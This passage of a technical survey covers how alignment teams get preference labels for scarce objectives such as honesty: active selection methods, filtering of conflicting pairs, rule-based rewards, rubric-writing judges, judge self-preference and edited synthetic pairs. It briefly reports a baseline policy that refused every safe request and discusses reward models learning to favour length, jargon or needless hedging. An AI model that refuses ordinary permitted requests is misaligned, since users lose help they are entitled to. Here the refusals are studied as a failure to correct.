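That zero is an extreme case of the *cold-start* problem. An acquisition rule relies on a model that has not yet learned the objective, and when labels are scarce, they may run out before the model is useful for choosing comparisons.

Before any labels arrive, the matrix $H$ in the Bayesian last layer is $\lambda I$, so the uncertainty of a response reduces to $\lVert z\rVert/\sqrt{\lambda}$, the length of its feature vector divided by a constant. The first queries therefore go to responses with unusually large features. These may be oddly formatted, very long or in another language, and there is no reason to expect them to be informative about honesty. In an ensemble, the first disagreements between heads come from their random starting weights. If an untrained head gives every pair a probability of 50%, all pairs have the same entropy and entropy sampling cannot rank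 them.

Early mistakes can also persist. In the earlier example, a reward model learned helpfulness from 1,000 honesty labels and was 95% confident in the more helpful response in every pair. If all the heads of an ensemble have learned this shortcut, they agree as firmly on the conflict pairs as on the rest. InfoMax then measures no uncertainty on the conflict pairs, $p(1-p)$ is equally low for every pair, and Zhao and Jun's rule treats the order as settled. These methods are therefore no more likely to request the labels that would correct the model than any others, and may be less likely to.

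A few bad rounds hardly matter in a large experiment. Melikidze and colleagues used 60,000 prompts in batches of 64, so they could retrain their reward model more than 900 times. A budget of 300 labels would last for fewer than five rounds of that size.

The safest first batch is chosen without using the model's predictions. The pairs can be random, or they can be chosen as in the warm-up phase of Zhao and Jun's algorithm, which picks pairs whose features cover every direction so that no gap estimate has a very large variance. D-optimal selection does something similar without a separate phase, because when every predicted probability is 50%, the factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for all pairs and the rule spreads its labels over different features. It still depends on a backbone whose features are related to the objective, and it can still select pairs for a feature that occurs only in a handful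 of odd responses.

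## Choosing which objective to label

After a rule selects a pair, the team still has to decide which objectives to label it under. If annotators judge every selected pair under all five of a team's objectives, 300 labels cover only 60 pairs. If they judge each pair under just one objective, the same 300 labels can cover 300 pairs, and the team can ask about honesty on one pair and harmlessness on the next. Qi, Hua and colleagues made this case for image classification in *Two-Dimensional Multi-Label Active Learning with An Efficient Online Adaptation Model*. They argued that annotators need to supply only some of an image's labels because the rest can be inferred from correlations between labels.

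Whether it is better to collect single labels depends on how annotators spend their time. If reading a prompt and two long answers takes four minutes and each judgment takes one more, a label on a new pair takes five minutes but a second label on the same pair takes only one, so it makes sense to label each pair on every objective. Single labels are worth collecting when each objective needs its own work or its own expert, such as fact-checking for honesty and a clinician for medical safety.

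### One round of OGC-DPO

Vu and colleagues designed OGC-DPO (objective-conditioned gradient coverage) for the case where each label costs the same. In each round, the policy generates three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. With five objectives, there are 15,000 possible labels, and the budget covers 300 of them.

The method compares two probabilities for each possible label. The policy's implicit reward gives $q$, the probability the policy assigns to the first response being better. A separate estimator for each objective $k$ gives $p_k$, the probability that an annotator would prefer the first response under that objective. Each estimator is a LoRA adapter trained with DPO on the labels for its own objective.

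If $Y$ is 1 when the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, the DPO gradient for the pair is $(q-Y)\,h$, where $h$ is a direction in the space of the policy's parameters. The label is still unknown, so OGC-DPO averages over it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ell] = (q - p_k)\,h$$

The direction $h$ is the same for every objective and only the *residual* $q - p_k$ differs, so one backward pass per pair is enough for all objectives.

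For a pair with $q = 0.6$, if the helpfulness estimator gives 0.65 and the harmlessness estimator gives 0.1, the residuals have sizes 0.05 and 0.5. The policy's preference is already close to the expected helpfulness label, so collecting that label would change little. On harmlessness, the annotator will probably prefer the response that the policy ranks lower, and the expected update is ten times as large.

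The residual alone would favour many near-copies of the same query, so the score also includes a measure of novelty. OGC-DPO compresses $h$ to 4,096 numbers and rescales it to length 1, which gives $\phi$. For each objective it keeps a coverage matrix $V_k$ that records the directions in which that objective already has labels:

$$u_k = |q-p_k|\,\sqrt{\phi^\top V_k^{-1}\phi}, \qquad V_k = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{labels for } k} (q-p_k)^2\,\phi\phi^\top$$

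The rule greedily selects the label with the highest score, updates the matrix for that objective only, recomputes the scores and repeats until the budget runs out. The other objectives' matrices don't change, so the same pair can still be worth labelling under another objective.

The novelty term lowers a label's score slowly. Vu and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$, so the harmlessness label in the example starts with a score of 0.5. Twelve earlier harmlessness labels with the same direction and residual would halve that score. Reducing it to 0.05, the helpfulness label's score, would take 396 such labels, more than a whole round's budget. The residual therefore determines most choices, and the novelty term mainly separates queries with similar residuals.

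The rule has a cold-start problem in the first round because $q$ and every $p_k$ are still 0.5 for every pair, which makes all the residuals zero. OGC-DPO therefore collects the first 300 labels at random, divided equally between the objectives, and uses them to train both the policy and the estimators.

After each round, the policy trains on that round's labels, with a separate DPO loss for each objective. Training combines the gradients using a method from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The method shifts the average gradient towards objectives that would otherwise gain least, and caps each objective's share of this correction at the weight the developer gave it.

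### When the residual is misleading

A pair with $q = p_k = 0.5$ scores zero, although its label is maximally uncertain. The two possible labels would push the policy equally hard in opposite directions, so the expected push is zero. This is sensible if the two responses are equally good. But the score does not measure epistemic uncertainty, so it also skips pairs about which the estimator has learned nothing.

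Conflict pairs, in contrast, tend to score highly even though the score has no term for conflict. In the example, the two estimators differ by 0.55, so the policy's preference must be at least 0.275 away from one of them. When all objectives agree on a pair, the policy can match every estimator and bring all the residuals close to zero. Conflict pairs made up 50–60% of the pairs that OGC-DPO selected on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

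Some of these conflicts are more informative than others. Vu and colleagues give the example of a request for help with a phishing website. One response refuses and offers guidance on collecting user data legitimately, while the other only refuses. The first scores 16.9 points higher on helpfulness and 6.2 lower on harmlessness, so the labels contain information about the trade-off. Their example of an uninformative conflict is a pair of near-identical refusals whose scores differ by 0.25 on helpfulness and 2.69 on harmlessness, in opposite directions.

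The score would not distinguish these well. A gap of 2.69 gives a 94% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model, so with an accurate estimator and an undecided policy, the harmlessness residual for the two refusals is 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.5 for such a policy. The rule could therefore use a good part of its budget on differences in phrasing.

### What OGC-DPO gained

Vu and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on datasets with two, four and five objectives. Each run had six rounds. They compared OGC-DPO with choosing single labels at random and with two active methods, ActiveDPO and APO, which choose whole pairs and label them under every objective. The table shows the average reward on the worse of the two objectives in PKU-SafeRLHF.

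| Method | What it buys | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Single labels | 5.43 | 3.79 | 8.54 |
| ActiveDPO | Whole pairs | 1.58 | 1.34 | 8.42 |
| APO | Whole pairs | 1.96 | 5.30 | 7.64 |
| OGC-DPO | Single labels | 6.74 | 7.66 | 9.13 |

With Qwen3.5-9B, the two older active methods improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, while OGC-DPO improved both. GPT-4o, which was not used for labelling, preferred the OGC-DPO policy to the starting model on 70% of prompts, compared with 66% for random selection and 41% for ActiveDPO.

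Random selection is the fairest comparison for OGC-DPO because it also selects single labels. It outperformed ActiveDPO with all three models and APO with two. Part of OGC-DPO's lead over the active methods may therefore come from spreading its labels over more pairs. Settling this would require running ActiveDPO on single labels or OGC-DPO on whole pairs.

The gains almost disappear with four or five objectives. OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all six of these settings, but it led the next best method by just 0.05 to 0.24 points, with scores around 70 to 80. The reported error margins come from repeating the evaluation three times, so they leave out the variation between training runs, which could easily be larger.

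The results with four and five objectives may reflect noisy labels rather than the difficulty of handling more objectives. Reward models stood in for annotators, and the first response won with probability $\sigma(R_0 - R_1)$, where $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the raw scores. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the scores often differ by several points, so most labels are nearly certain. The reward model for the other two datasets gives scores of around 0.7 or 0.8, with tiny gaps between them. In one pair that Vu and colleagues print, the response with the correct format leads by 0.0195 on helpfulness, which gives it a 50.5% chance of winning. Reducing the sampling error to 0.5 percentage points, the size of that advantage over chance, would take about 10,000 labels, and each experiment had 1,800. If this pair is typical, the experiments with four and five objectives trained mostly on nearly random labels and provide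 little evidence about how the method scales.

Vu and colleagues also ran OGC-DPO without conflict pairs, filling the budget with pairs on which the objectives agreed. Average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The largest drops were on PKU-SafeRLHF, for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B. Drops on the other datasets were small. Given the noise in those labels, the evidence for keeping conflict pairs comes mostly from one dataset with two objectives.

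### A scarce objective next to a rich one

Every objective in these experiments started with no labels and received an equal share of the first round, so none was under-represented in the usual sense. A real team might have 300 labels for honesty and 500,000 for helpfulness. The honesty estimator would then be much worse than the helpfulness estimator, and an error in $p_k$ carries over directly into the residual.

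Suppose the harmlessness estimator in the earlier example had mostly learned helpfulness, and gave 0.6 instead of 0.1. The residual would fall from 0.5 to zero, and OGC-DPO would skip the label that could correct the mistake. An estimator that has learned very little, say one for honesty, gives about 0.5 for every pair, so its objective gets few labels early in training, when $q$ is also close to 0.5. Later, its highest scores go to the pairs the policy is most confident about, regardless of how annotators would judge their honesty.

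To test how much the estimators matter, Vu and colleagues skipped training them on the first round of labels. With Llama-3.2-3B, the average reward was then lower in every later round on all three datasets. A team with a scarce objective could reserve a fixed share of the budget for it and use part of that share on random pairs. The team would then keep collecting labels for that objective even when the estimator is wrong, although Vu and colleagues did not test such a quota.

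The reward models that supplied the labels also scored the finished policies. Human annotators make systematic errors and disagree with each other, so gains measured by people would probably be smaller.

### Methods that filter out conflict pairs

Several methods instead remove conflict pairs before training. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pair only if the winner scores higher on every objective. In HelpSteer2, 60% of pairs fail this test for helpfulness and harmlessness.

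The model was already trained for harmlessness before it was trained on helpfulness data. The harmless rate is the share of dangerous requests that the model handled safely, and the helpful win rate is measured against an earlier version of the model.

| Helpfulness data used | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
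| Only pairs that fail the test | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Only pairs that pass the test | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Filtering preserved harmlessness but removed about four fifths of the gain in helpfulness. Some of that loss may come from having fewer pairs. To replace the discarded data, Xu and colleagues sampled eight new responses per prompt and chose the pair with the widest helpfulness gap among those that passed the filter. This brought the helpful win rate back to 71.1%, with a harmless rate of 84.4%. Adding back some mild conflict pairs, up to 20%, raised helpfulness to 74.3% but lowered harmlessness to 75.0%.

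These results seem to contradict Vu and colleagues because the conflict pairs carried different labels. In Xu and colleagues' second stage, every pair had a helpfulness label and none had a harmlessness label, so the policy learned to prefer the more harmful response on conflict pairs. OGC-DPO can collect the harmlessness label for such a pair. A conflict pair is dangerous when it is labelled only for the objective that has more labels, and the remedy may be to collect the missing label instead of deleting the pair.

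*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the best results for filtering. Each pair of responses has a label for one aspect of quality, and small reward models predict how strongly the other aspects favour the same response. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with the strongest agreement gave a length-corrected win rate of 26.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, compared with 21.1% for the full dataset and 19.6% for a random 30%. But Zhang and colleagues treat conflicts mainly as errors in the data, and they target a single overall preference, for which a pair with conflicting aspects is often a poor example. If the scarce objective is honesty, the same filter keeps an honesty label only when the other objectives already predict it.

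A softer filter can also reduce performance on the objective itself. *VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts a pair's score gaps on all objectives on a common scale, then measures the cosine of the angle between the list of gaps and a list of ones. Equal gaps give 1, while gaps of 2 and −1 give 0.32. Filtering with a threshold of 0.7 raised the helpfulness of a policy trained on harmlessness pairs from −1.62 to 1.25, but lowered its harmlessness from 1.12 to 0.71. Stricter thresholds improved the balance between objectives but narrowed the range of trade-offs developers could choose from.

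Strict filtering also becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows. With 15 objectives, *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had fewer than 2,000 pairs left from 20,000 prompts. Even if the winner had an independent 85% chance of scoring higher on each of the other 14 objectives, only about 10% of pairs would pass the filter. Filtering also requires a label or a reliable reward model for every objective on every pair, which a team lacks for the scarce objective.

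### Learning one user's weights

A developer also needs conflict pairs to find out how much someone cares about each objective. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) introduces AMPLe, a method for estimating this. AMPLe assumes that accurate rewards for each objective already exist and that a user's overall preference is a weighted sum of them. The user says which of two responses they prefer overall, and AMPLe uses these comparisons to estimate the weights.

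Suppose one response leads by 1 point on helpfulness and trails by 3 on harmlessness. If the weights sum to one, a user who prefers it must give helpfulness a weight above 0.75. AMPLe then lowers the probability of all smaller weights without ruling them out, since the user may have made a mistake. It chooses the question whose answer is closest to 50:50 under its current probabilities, so either answer makes about half of the possible weights less likely. A pair in which one response scores higher on every objective is useless here, because every set of weights predicts the same answer.

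AMPLe needs very few labels because it has few numbers to learn. With four objectives, its estimates settled within 40 comparisons from a fairly reliable simulated user and within 20 from a perfectly reliable one. In a test with simulated users, responses based on its estimates beat those based on randomly chosen questions 76% of the time. But AMPLe can't create a reward for an under-represented objective. If the honesty reward mostly reflects helpfulness, the weight AMPLe estimates for "honesty" will in effect be a second weight for helpfulness.

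## Labels from a language model given a written criterion

Most objectives are easier to describe than to collect labels for. A team that can collect only 300 human judgments on honesty can still write a one-page criterion for it, and a language-model judge can apply that criterion to as many pairs of responses as the team likes. The judge reads the criterion, a prompt and two responses, then outputs a label, or it reads a single response and outputs a score. Developers either use the output directly as the reward or collect many labels and train a reward model on them. Both approaches are known as *AI feedback*.

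Labels are then no longer scarce, but the team still needs human judgments to check whether the judge applies the criterion as people would.

### From a constitution to rules

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless using about ten written principles and no human labels for harm. A model first criticised and rewrote its own responses to harmful requests, then learned from the rewrites. Next, it wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model answered a multiple-choice question about which was better according to one of the principles. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on these labels and human labels for helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm.

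Principles this broad leave the judge to decide what counts as harmful, as Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Their method, developed at OpenAI, splits a policy on refusals into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true of a response. A weighted sum of these features is added to the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness:

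$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

There are only 18 to 23 features, depending on the type of request, so the weights are easy to fit. Under the rules, a polite refusal of a dangerous request ranks above a preachy one, and a preachy one ranks above compliance. A model can therefore write responses of each kind, and fitting adjusts the weights until the better response scores at least one point higher. About 300 prompts per type of request were enough.

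Mu and colleagues used 518 human-labelled responses to improve the wording of the grader's prompts. The labels recorded which propositions were true of each response, not which response was better. For comparison, they trained another policy on human ratings of four responses to each of several thousand prompts. In a human evaluation, the rule-based policy avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of safe requests. The policy trained on human ratings avoided unsafe content 100% of the time but answered 84.7% of safe requests. When they cut the human ratings to 518 responses, that policy did slightly worse on both measures, although the two sets of labels came from different annotators.

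The first policy trained on the human data refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts in the data included a needless refusal as a bad example, so the reward model had few examples of refusals being the worse response. A rule applied directly during training penalises each needless refusal as it occurs. Rules are also quicker to correct. Some annotators had favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. Removing that preference from a rule takes a one-line edit instead of relabelling the data.

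The savings depend on a capable grader. The largest model judged the propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest 43.8%, which is worse than chance. The largest model's score is probably slightly too high, because the same labelled set had guided the wording of the prompts.

### A worked example: admitting uncertainty

Suppose a team wants its model to admit uncertainty and has only a few dozen labelled pairs. A user asks when the bridge in a small town opened, and the model gives one of three answers:

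- A: "It opened in 1931."
- B: "I don't know the exact year. It was probably the 1920s or 1930s, and the county archive should have the date."
- C: "I am an AI and can make mistakes, but it opened in 1931."

If the criterion is simply "prefer the response that admits uncertainty", the judge has to decide whether C's disclaimer counts. Separate checks settle the matter in advance:

| Check | Points | A | B | C |
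|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says which claim is uncertain | +2 | No | Yes | No |
| Says how to find out | +1 | No | Yes | No |
| Gives a general disclaimer that is not about any particular claim | −1 | No | No | Yes |
| Total | | 0 | 3 | −1 |

A judge can answer each of these questions more reliably than the original one, and the few dozen labels can now be used to set three weights rather than train a whole reward model.

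But the checks don't measure whether the model was uncertain. If it was rightly certain that the bridge opened in 1931, A is the best answer and B hedges needlessly, yet B still gets 3 points. A policy trained on this reward would learn to hedge even on well-known facts, such as the boiling point of water. Deducting points for hedging on well-known facts would help with water but not with the bridge, because the judge cannot determine from the text how certain the policy is.

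The team could instead sample ten answers to the same question from the policy. If nine of them are 1931, the answer needs little hedging. This check needs more than the text of one response, and it still fails when the policy repeats the same mistake every time. It also doesn't resolve questions of degree, such as whether "probably" should mean 60% or 90%.

Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to write for subjective qualities, such as whether an essay is good, and suggest using a reward model trained on human preferences for those qualities. A team working on an under-represented objective does not have such a model for it.

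### Reward models that follow a principle

An ordinary reward model has its objective fixed in its weights. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that takes the objective as input, written as a principle. Given the principle, a prompt and a list of responses, the model writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the responses. A team with a new objective would only have to write a new principle.

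The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a test called RABench. Four large language models scored every response from 1 to 5 under the given principle, and an algorithm looked for the longest ranking in which a large enough majority, such as three of the four, supported every pairwise order. This produced about 4,000 training examples, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs, with no human labels. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, penalising it more for misordering two responses of very different quality than two of similar quality.

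On the 50 unseen principles, the 8-billion-parameter model ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the same model before training and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. A version trained without principles scored 67.4%, so the model uses the principles it is given. Training by imitation instead of reinforcement learning gave 62.3%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to memorisation.

"Right" here means agreement with the four models. GPT-4.1 was one of them, which helps explain its high score, and the same four had labelled the training data. Human annotators checked the test set, but only by judging whether finished rankings were valid, and people tend to approve some rankings this way that they would not have produced themselves. The test therefore shows that a small model can learn to apply new principles much as large models do, but it is weaker evidence that either small or large models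 apply them as people would.

The unseen principles also came from the same team and the same five categories as the training principles, so a new principle such as "Use clear language without jargon" is still of a familiar kind. The paper doesn't test any objective as far from the training data as respecting the norms of a small religious community.

The closest example is a case study on safety, for which Yu and colleagues wrote one detailed principle: refuse harmful requests, don't refuse safe ones, and be gentle and offer alternatives when refusing. They trained a policy on 2,000 prompts with no preference pairs. It refused slightly fewer safe requests than before, still refused most harmful ones, and offered alternatives more often. But safety is well covered in pre-training, and GPT-4.1 both helped to label the training data and judged the quality of the policy's writing.

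The wording of the principle also matters. Principles that stated clear priorities and structured rules generally worked best on RM-Bench, a test that includes correct but plain answers paired with wrong but polished ones.

### How OpenRubrics writes and filters criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to a particular prompt. People can write rubrics, but doing so for thousands of prompts is expensive. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, had a language model infer them from existing preference data, then discarded those that failed to reproduce the known labels:

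1. Sort the responses to a prompt from best to worst, using the known labels.
2. Show a language model the sorted responses and ask for a rubric. It should contain hard rules taken from the prompt, such as a length limit, and general principles that explain the order. The principles may not mention the topic.
3. Give a judge the rubric and each possible pair of responses, without the label, and ask which is better.
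4. Discard the rubric if the judge matches the known labels on fewer than half of the pairs.
5. If the rubric survives, keep only the pairs that the judge got right.

Four responses make six pairs. If the judge gets four of them right, the rubric is kept with those four pairs, and the other two are removed from the training data. The paper describes one model doing both the writing and the judging, but its list of settings gives GPT-4.1-Mini for writing and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite for judging.

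The researchers then fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on the surviving data, one to write a rubric from the prompt alone and the other to judge with it. The pair averaged 70.1 across ten sets of test questions, compared with 57.7 for the same base model prompted to do both jobs. The judge's training also included labelled comparisons, so rubrics do not account for the whole gain.

Giving Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite a rubric, without fine-tuning it, raised its average score from 64.9 to 71.3. Nearly half of this gain came from one test of following precise instructions, where its score rose from 13.2 to 42.5. It gained 1.1 points on HelpSteer3, a set of general preferences, and lost 10 on ordinary chat. Rubrics seem to help most when a response can clearly pass or fail a requirement, which is only partly true of admitting uncertainty.

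### Why the filter weakens when labels are scarce

Many preference datasets have only one winner and one loser per prompt, so the filter tests each rubric on a single pair. A useless rubric, which leaves the judge guessing, then passes half the time. More responses per prompt don't help at this threshold, because a useless rubric would match at least three of six labels 66% of the time if the guesses were independent.

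Repeated attempts make this worse. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar check to image generation, writing five rubrics for each labelled pair and revising those that fail. If all five were useless, at least one would still pass by chance on the first attempt for 97% of pairs. The paper calls the check a "weak safeguard" against a model reinforcing its own errors. Even so, the same judges were 1.7 to 6.3 points more accurate with the rubrics than without them, so most of the rubrics evidently had some use.

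Passing is also weak evidence because the model wrote the rubric to explain that pair. A fairer test would use pairs the model had not seen. On 20 new pairs, a rubric no better than chance would get 15 or more right in 2% of tests, while a rubric that is right on 80% of pairs would do so in 80% of tests. This test works for a general rubric, such as one on honesty, that applies to many prompts, but not for a rubric written for a single prompt. The test also uses 20 labels, which is a third of the total if the team has only 60.

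Conflict pairs cause a more serious problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 honesty labels, the more honest response was also the more helpful one in 950 pairs. A rubric that describes helpfulness would reproduce all 950 labels and pass the filter as a rubric for honesty. The filter in step 5 also deletes human labels that could have corrected the judge. Suppose the judge leans towards helpfulness and gets 95% of the agreeing pairs right but only 40% of the 50 conflict pairs. About 900 agreeing pairs and 20 conflict pairs survive, so the conflict pairs fall from 5% of the data to about 2%.

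Without human labels for an objective, the filter can only compare one model's judgements with another's. OpenRubrics already does this for its science and medical prompts, where two existing reward models picked the best and worst responses and a rubric passed if it reproduced their choice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may inherit biases from the models and datasets, particularly on subjective or culturally sensitive criteria.

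### Training the rubric writer and grounding the rubric

Two later systems are designed to get better rubrics from the same kind of labels. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which uses the filter as a training signal. One model writes a rubric, another uses it to judge a pair, and the writer gets a reward of 1 if the judge picks the known winner. The judge trains while the rubrics stay fixed, then the writer trains against the improved judge, and the two keep alternating.

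This raised the average on the ten tests from 70.1 to 74.8. Training the writer first gave 72.4, probably because an untrained judge often judges wrongly even with a good rubric. On a test of creative writing, which was not in the training data, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2% and the OpenRubrics model 60.3%.

The writer never sees the responses, so it cannot tell the judge which one to choose. But its reward depends only on reproducing the labels, so a rubric about helpfulness could still earn most of the reward when the labels are for honesty.

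In *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a large model first picks the aspects of quality that matter for a prompt and assesses each of two responses on them. It must quote the relevant words from both the prompt and the response as evidence. It then turns the differences between the two assessments into a short rubric, which must reproduce the known label.

The CDRRM researchers kept their rubrics short because those in OpenRubrics were redundant. Most OpenRubrics examples had at least seven criteria, but when the researchers randomly deleted a few criteria and retrained a reward model, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points.

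CDRRM also separates the effect of rubrics from the effect of training the judge. An 8-billion-parameter judge with no extra training averaged 76.4% on three benchmarks when judging directly, 79.0% with rubrics written in one step, and 85.8% with CDRRM's rubrics. The model that wrote CDRRM's rubrics had trained on only 3,000 examples. The average was 85.6% when it trained on 1,000 examples and 86.0% when it trained on 12,000.

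The labels behind these numbers were for general preference, which the 235-billion-parameter model that wrote the training rubrics had already learned well. A thousand examples were enough to train a smaller model to write useful rubrics about familiar qualities, which looks encouraging for objectives with few labels, but an unfamiliar quality could require many more.

According to the paper's formula, CDRRM's writer also reads both responses, unlike the writers in the other two systems. In one of the paper's examples, a response breaks off mid-sentence, and the first criterion forbids that. Criteria this specific catch errors that a general rubric would miss. But the writer has then done much of the judging, and if it is biased towards one response, it can choose criteria that favour that response.

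### Judges that favour their own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text over text by other models or people. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, measured it in two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each model, they collected summaries of 100 news articles from five sources: the Llama model itself, three other models of similar size, and a human writer. The Llama model then compared every pair of summaries in both orders, and they recorded the probability it gave to each choice.

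Self-preference is the average probability for the judge's own summaries minus the average for the rest. It was 0.258 for the smaller model and 0.238 for the larger one. With five sources compared equally often, a self-preference of 0.258 means the judge's own summaries won about 71% of the time and the others about 45%.

Next, they fine-tuned the judges on answers to general questions, written by people, by Llama alone, or by several models:

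| Fine-tuning data | 8B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| Answers from Llama | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 |
| Answers from several models | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 |
| Answers from people | −0.013 | 0.060 |

The ranges for the 70B judge cover answers from small, medium and large models. Human data reduced self-preference the most, even though it only trained the judges to write more like people and contained no judgments about which text is better. Self-preference is linked to how predictable a text is to the judge, so training on less familiar writing may weaken the advantage of the judge's own style.

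The near-zero result for the smaller judge is less impressive than it looks. After training on human answers, the judge chose the summaries from every source almost exactly half the time, as would a judge that could no longer tell good summaries from bad ones. Schaffelder and Gatt did not check the judges against independent ratings of quality, so some of the original preference may also have reflected real differences in quality.

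Even after fine-tuning, the larger judge strongly favoured text by models over text by people. Its scores imply that human summaries won less than 1% of comparisons before fine-tuning and about 10% afterwards. This matters more than self-preference for a team whose few good examples of an objective are written by people, because the judge could mark those examples down for their style, regardless of how well they meet the objective.

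The experiment covered one family of models, now fairly old, and one kind of English text. Its exact figures may not hold for newer judges.

### When a judge's errors reach the reward model

Collecting more labels from a judge, as from human annotators, averages out random errors but not systematic ones. Some systematic errors arise because length, a familiar style or a particular way of hedging influences the judge. Others come from a gap in the criterion, as in the bridge example, and even a judge that applies the criterion perfectly will make the same error every time.

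Suppose two responses are equally good, but the judge picks the one in its own style 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these labels gives that style a lead of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ points. It will then rank a response in that style above any response in another style whose true advantage is less than 0.85. Using the judge directly as the reward avoids adding a second model's errors, but the policy still learns to write in the favoured style.

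If the same policy wrote both responses in every pair, the judge's self-preference largely cancels out, although it may still favour whichever response is longer or closer to its own style. If the responses come from many models, the judge can consistently favour one model family. Position bias, the tendency to favour whichever response comes first, is easier to remove. Xu and colleagues ask the judge about each pair in both orders and average the results, so a judge that always picks the response shown first gives both responses a reward of 0.5.

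Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If four judges are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, three or more will be wrong on the same pair less than 3% of the time. If they share a bias, they can all be wrong on the same 20% of pairs, and their agreement makes the labels look more reliable than they are. Judges trained on similar text, or on each other's outputs, probably share many biases. The same problem arises when a model labels its own training data ("Reward models that label their own training data").

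A team can detect a shared bias by having people label a random sample of the judge's pairs, and can use the same sample to estimate and correct the error ("Correcting machine labels with a small human sample"). The sample needs enough conflict pairs to show whether the judge confuses honesty with helpfulness.

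## Building pairs whose order is known in advance

A team can avoid having a judge compare two finished responses by producing them in a way that determines in advance which is better. For example, it can insert a false claim into a copy of an accurate answer and label the original as better. The result is a *synthetic pair*, meaning a preference pair whose responses, label or both come from a model or a rule. These labels take little effort to produce, but they are only as reliable as the assumption that the method makes one response better than the other.

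### Editing a single response

The most direct method is to rewrite a response following an instruction to change one quality, so that the two versions should differ only in that quality. Researchers call the two versions a *counterfactual pair*. Their order is certain if the edit changes nothing else that matters and the change always makes the response worse (or always better), but either condition can fail.

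Suppose a team has few labels for admitting uncertainty, so it asks a model to delete the caveats from good answers. A user asks how many people live in a small village:

- Preferred: "The village has roughly 400 residents, but that figure may be years out of date."
- Rejected: "The village has 400 residents."

Removing the caveat also makes the answer ten words shorter. A reward model might have two features, one that equals 1 when there is a caveat and one that counts length in tens of words. The two answers differ by 1 on both features. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the difference in its feature, so if both weights start at zero, they stay equal. If both have reached $w$, the preferred answer scores $2.5w$ and the rejected one $0.5w$. A confident answer with 30 words of filler scores $3w$, which is higher than either.

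More pairs of this kind would not help, because when every pair differs by 1 on both features, the Fisher information matrix has four equal entries and a determinant of zero. One remedy is to pad the rejected answer: "The village has 400 residents, and it lies in a quiet valley near the river." Both answers now have 15 words, so the caveat is the only feature that differs. If the reward model already favours long answers, some of the rejected answers need to be longer than the preferred ones, because pairs of equal length do nothing to lower the length weight.

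The other condition fails when the question is easy. For example, deleting a caveat from an answer about the boiling point of water improves the answer, so the automatic label is wrong.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed that preference training can greatly amplify a small difference between responses. Llama-3.2-3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO training to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it wrote an average of 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training on pairs in which both answers had three headings left the average at 6.1, so the one extra heading caused the change. Training the model to imitate the three-heading answers lowered the average to 4.4. The preference pairs indicated which way to change the number of headings but not when to stop, and an accidental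 difference of ten words could grow in the same way.

### Measuring and correcting biases with edited pairs

Edited pairs can also show which features a reward model rewards by mistake. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025): length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to add a feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites because comparing a rewrite with the original answer would have mixed the effect of the feature with other effects of rewriting.

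They made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged every pair. Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference dataset, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% for the reward models and 20.9% for people.

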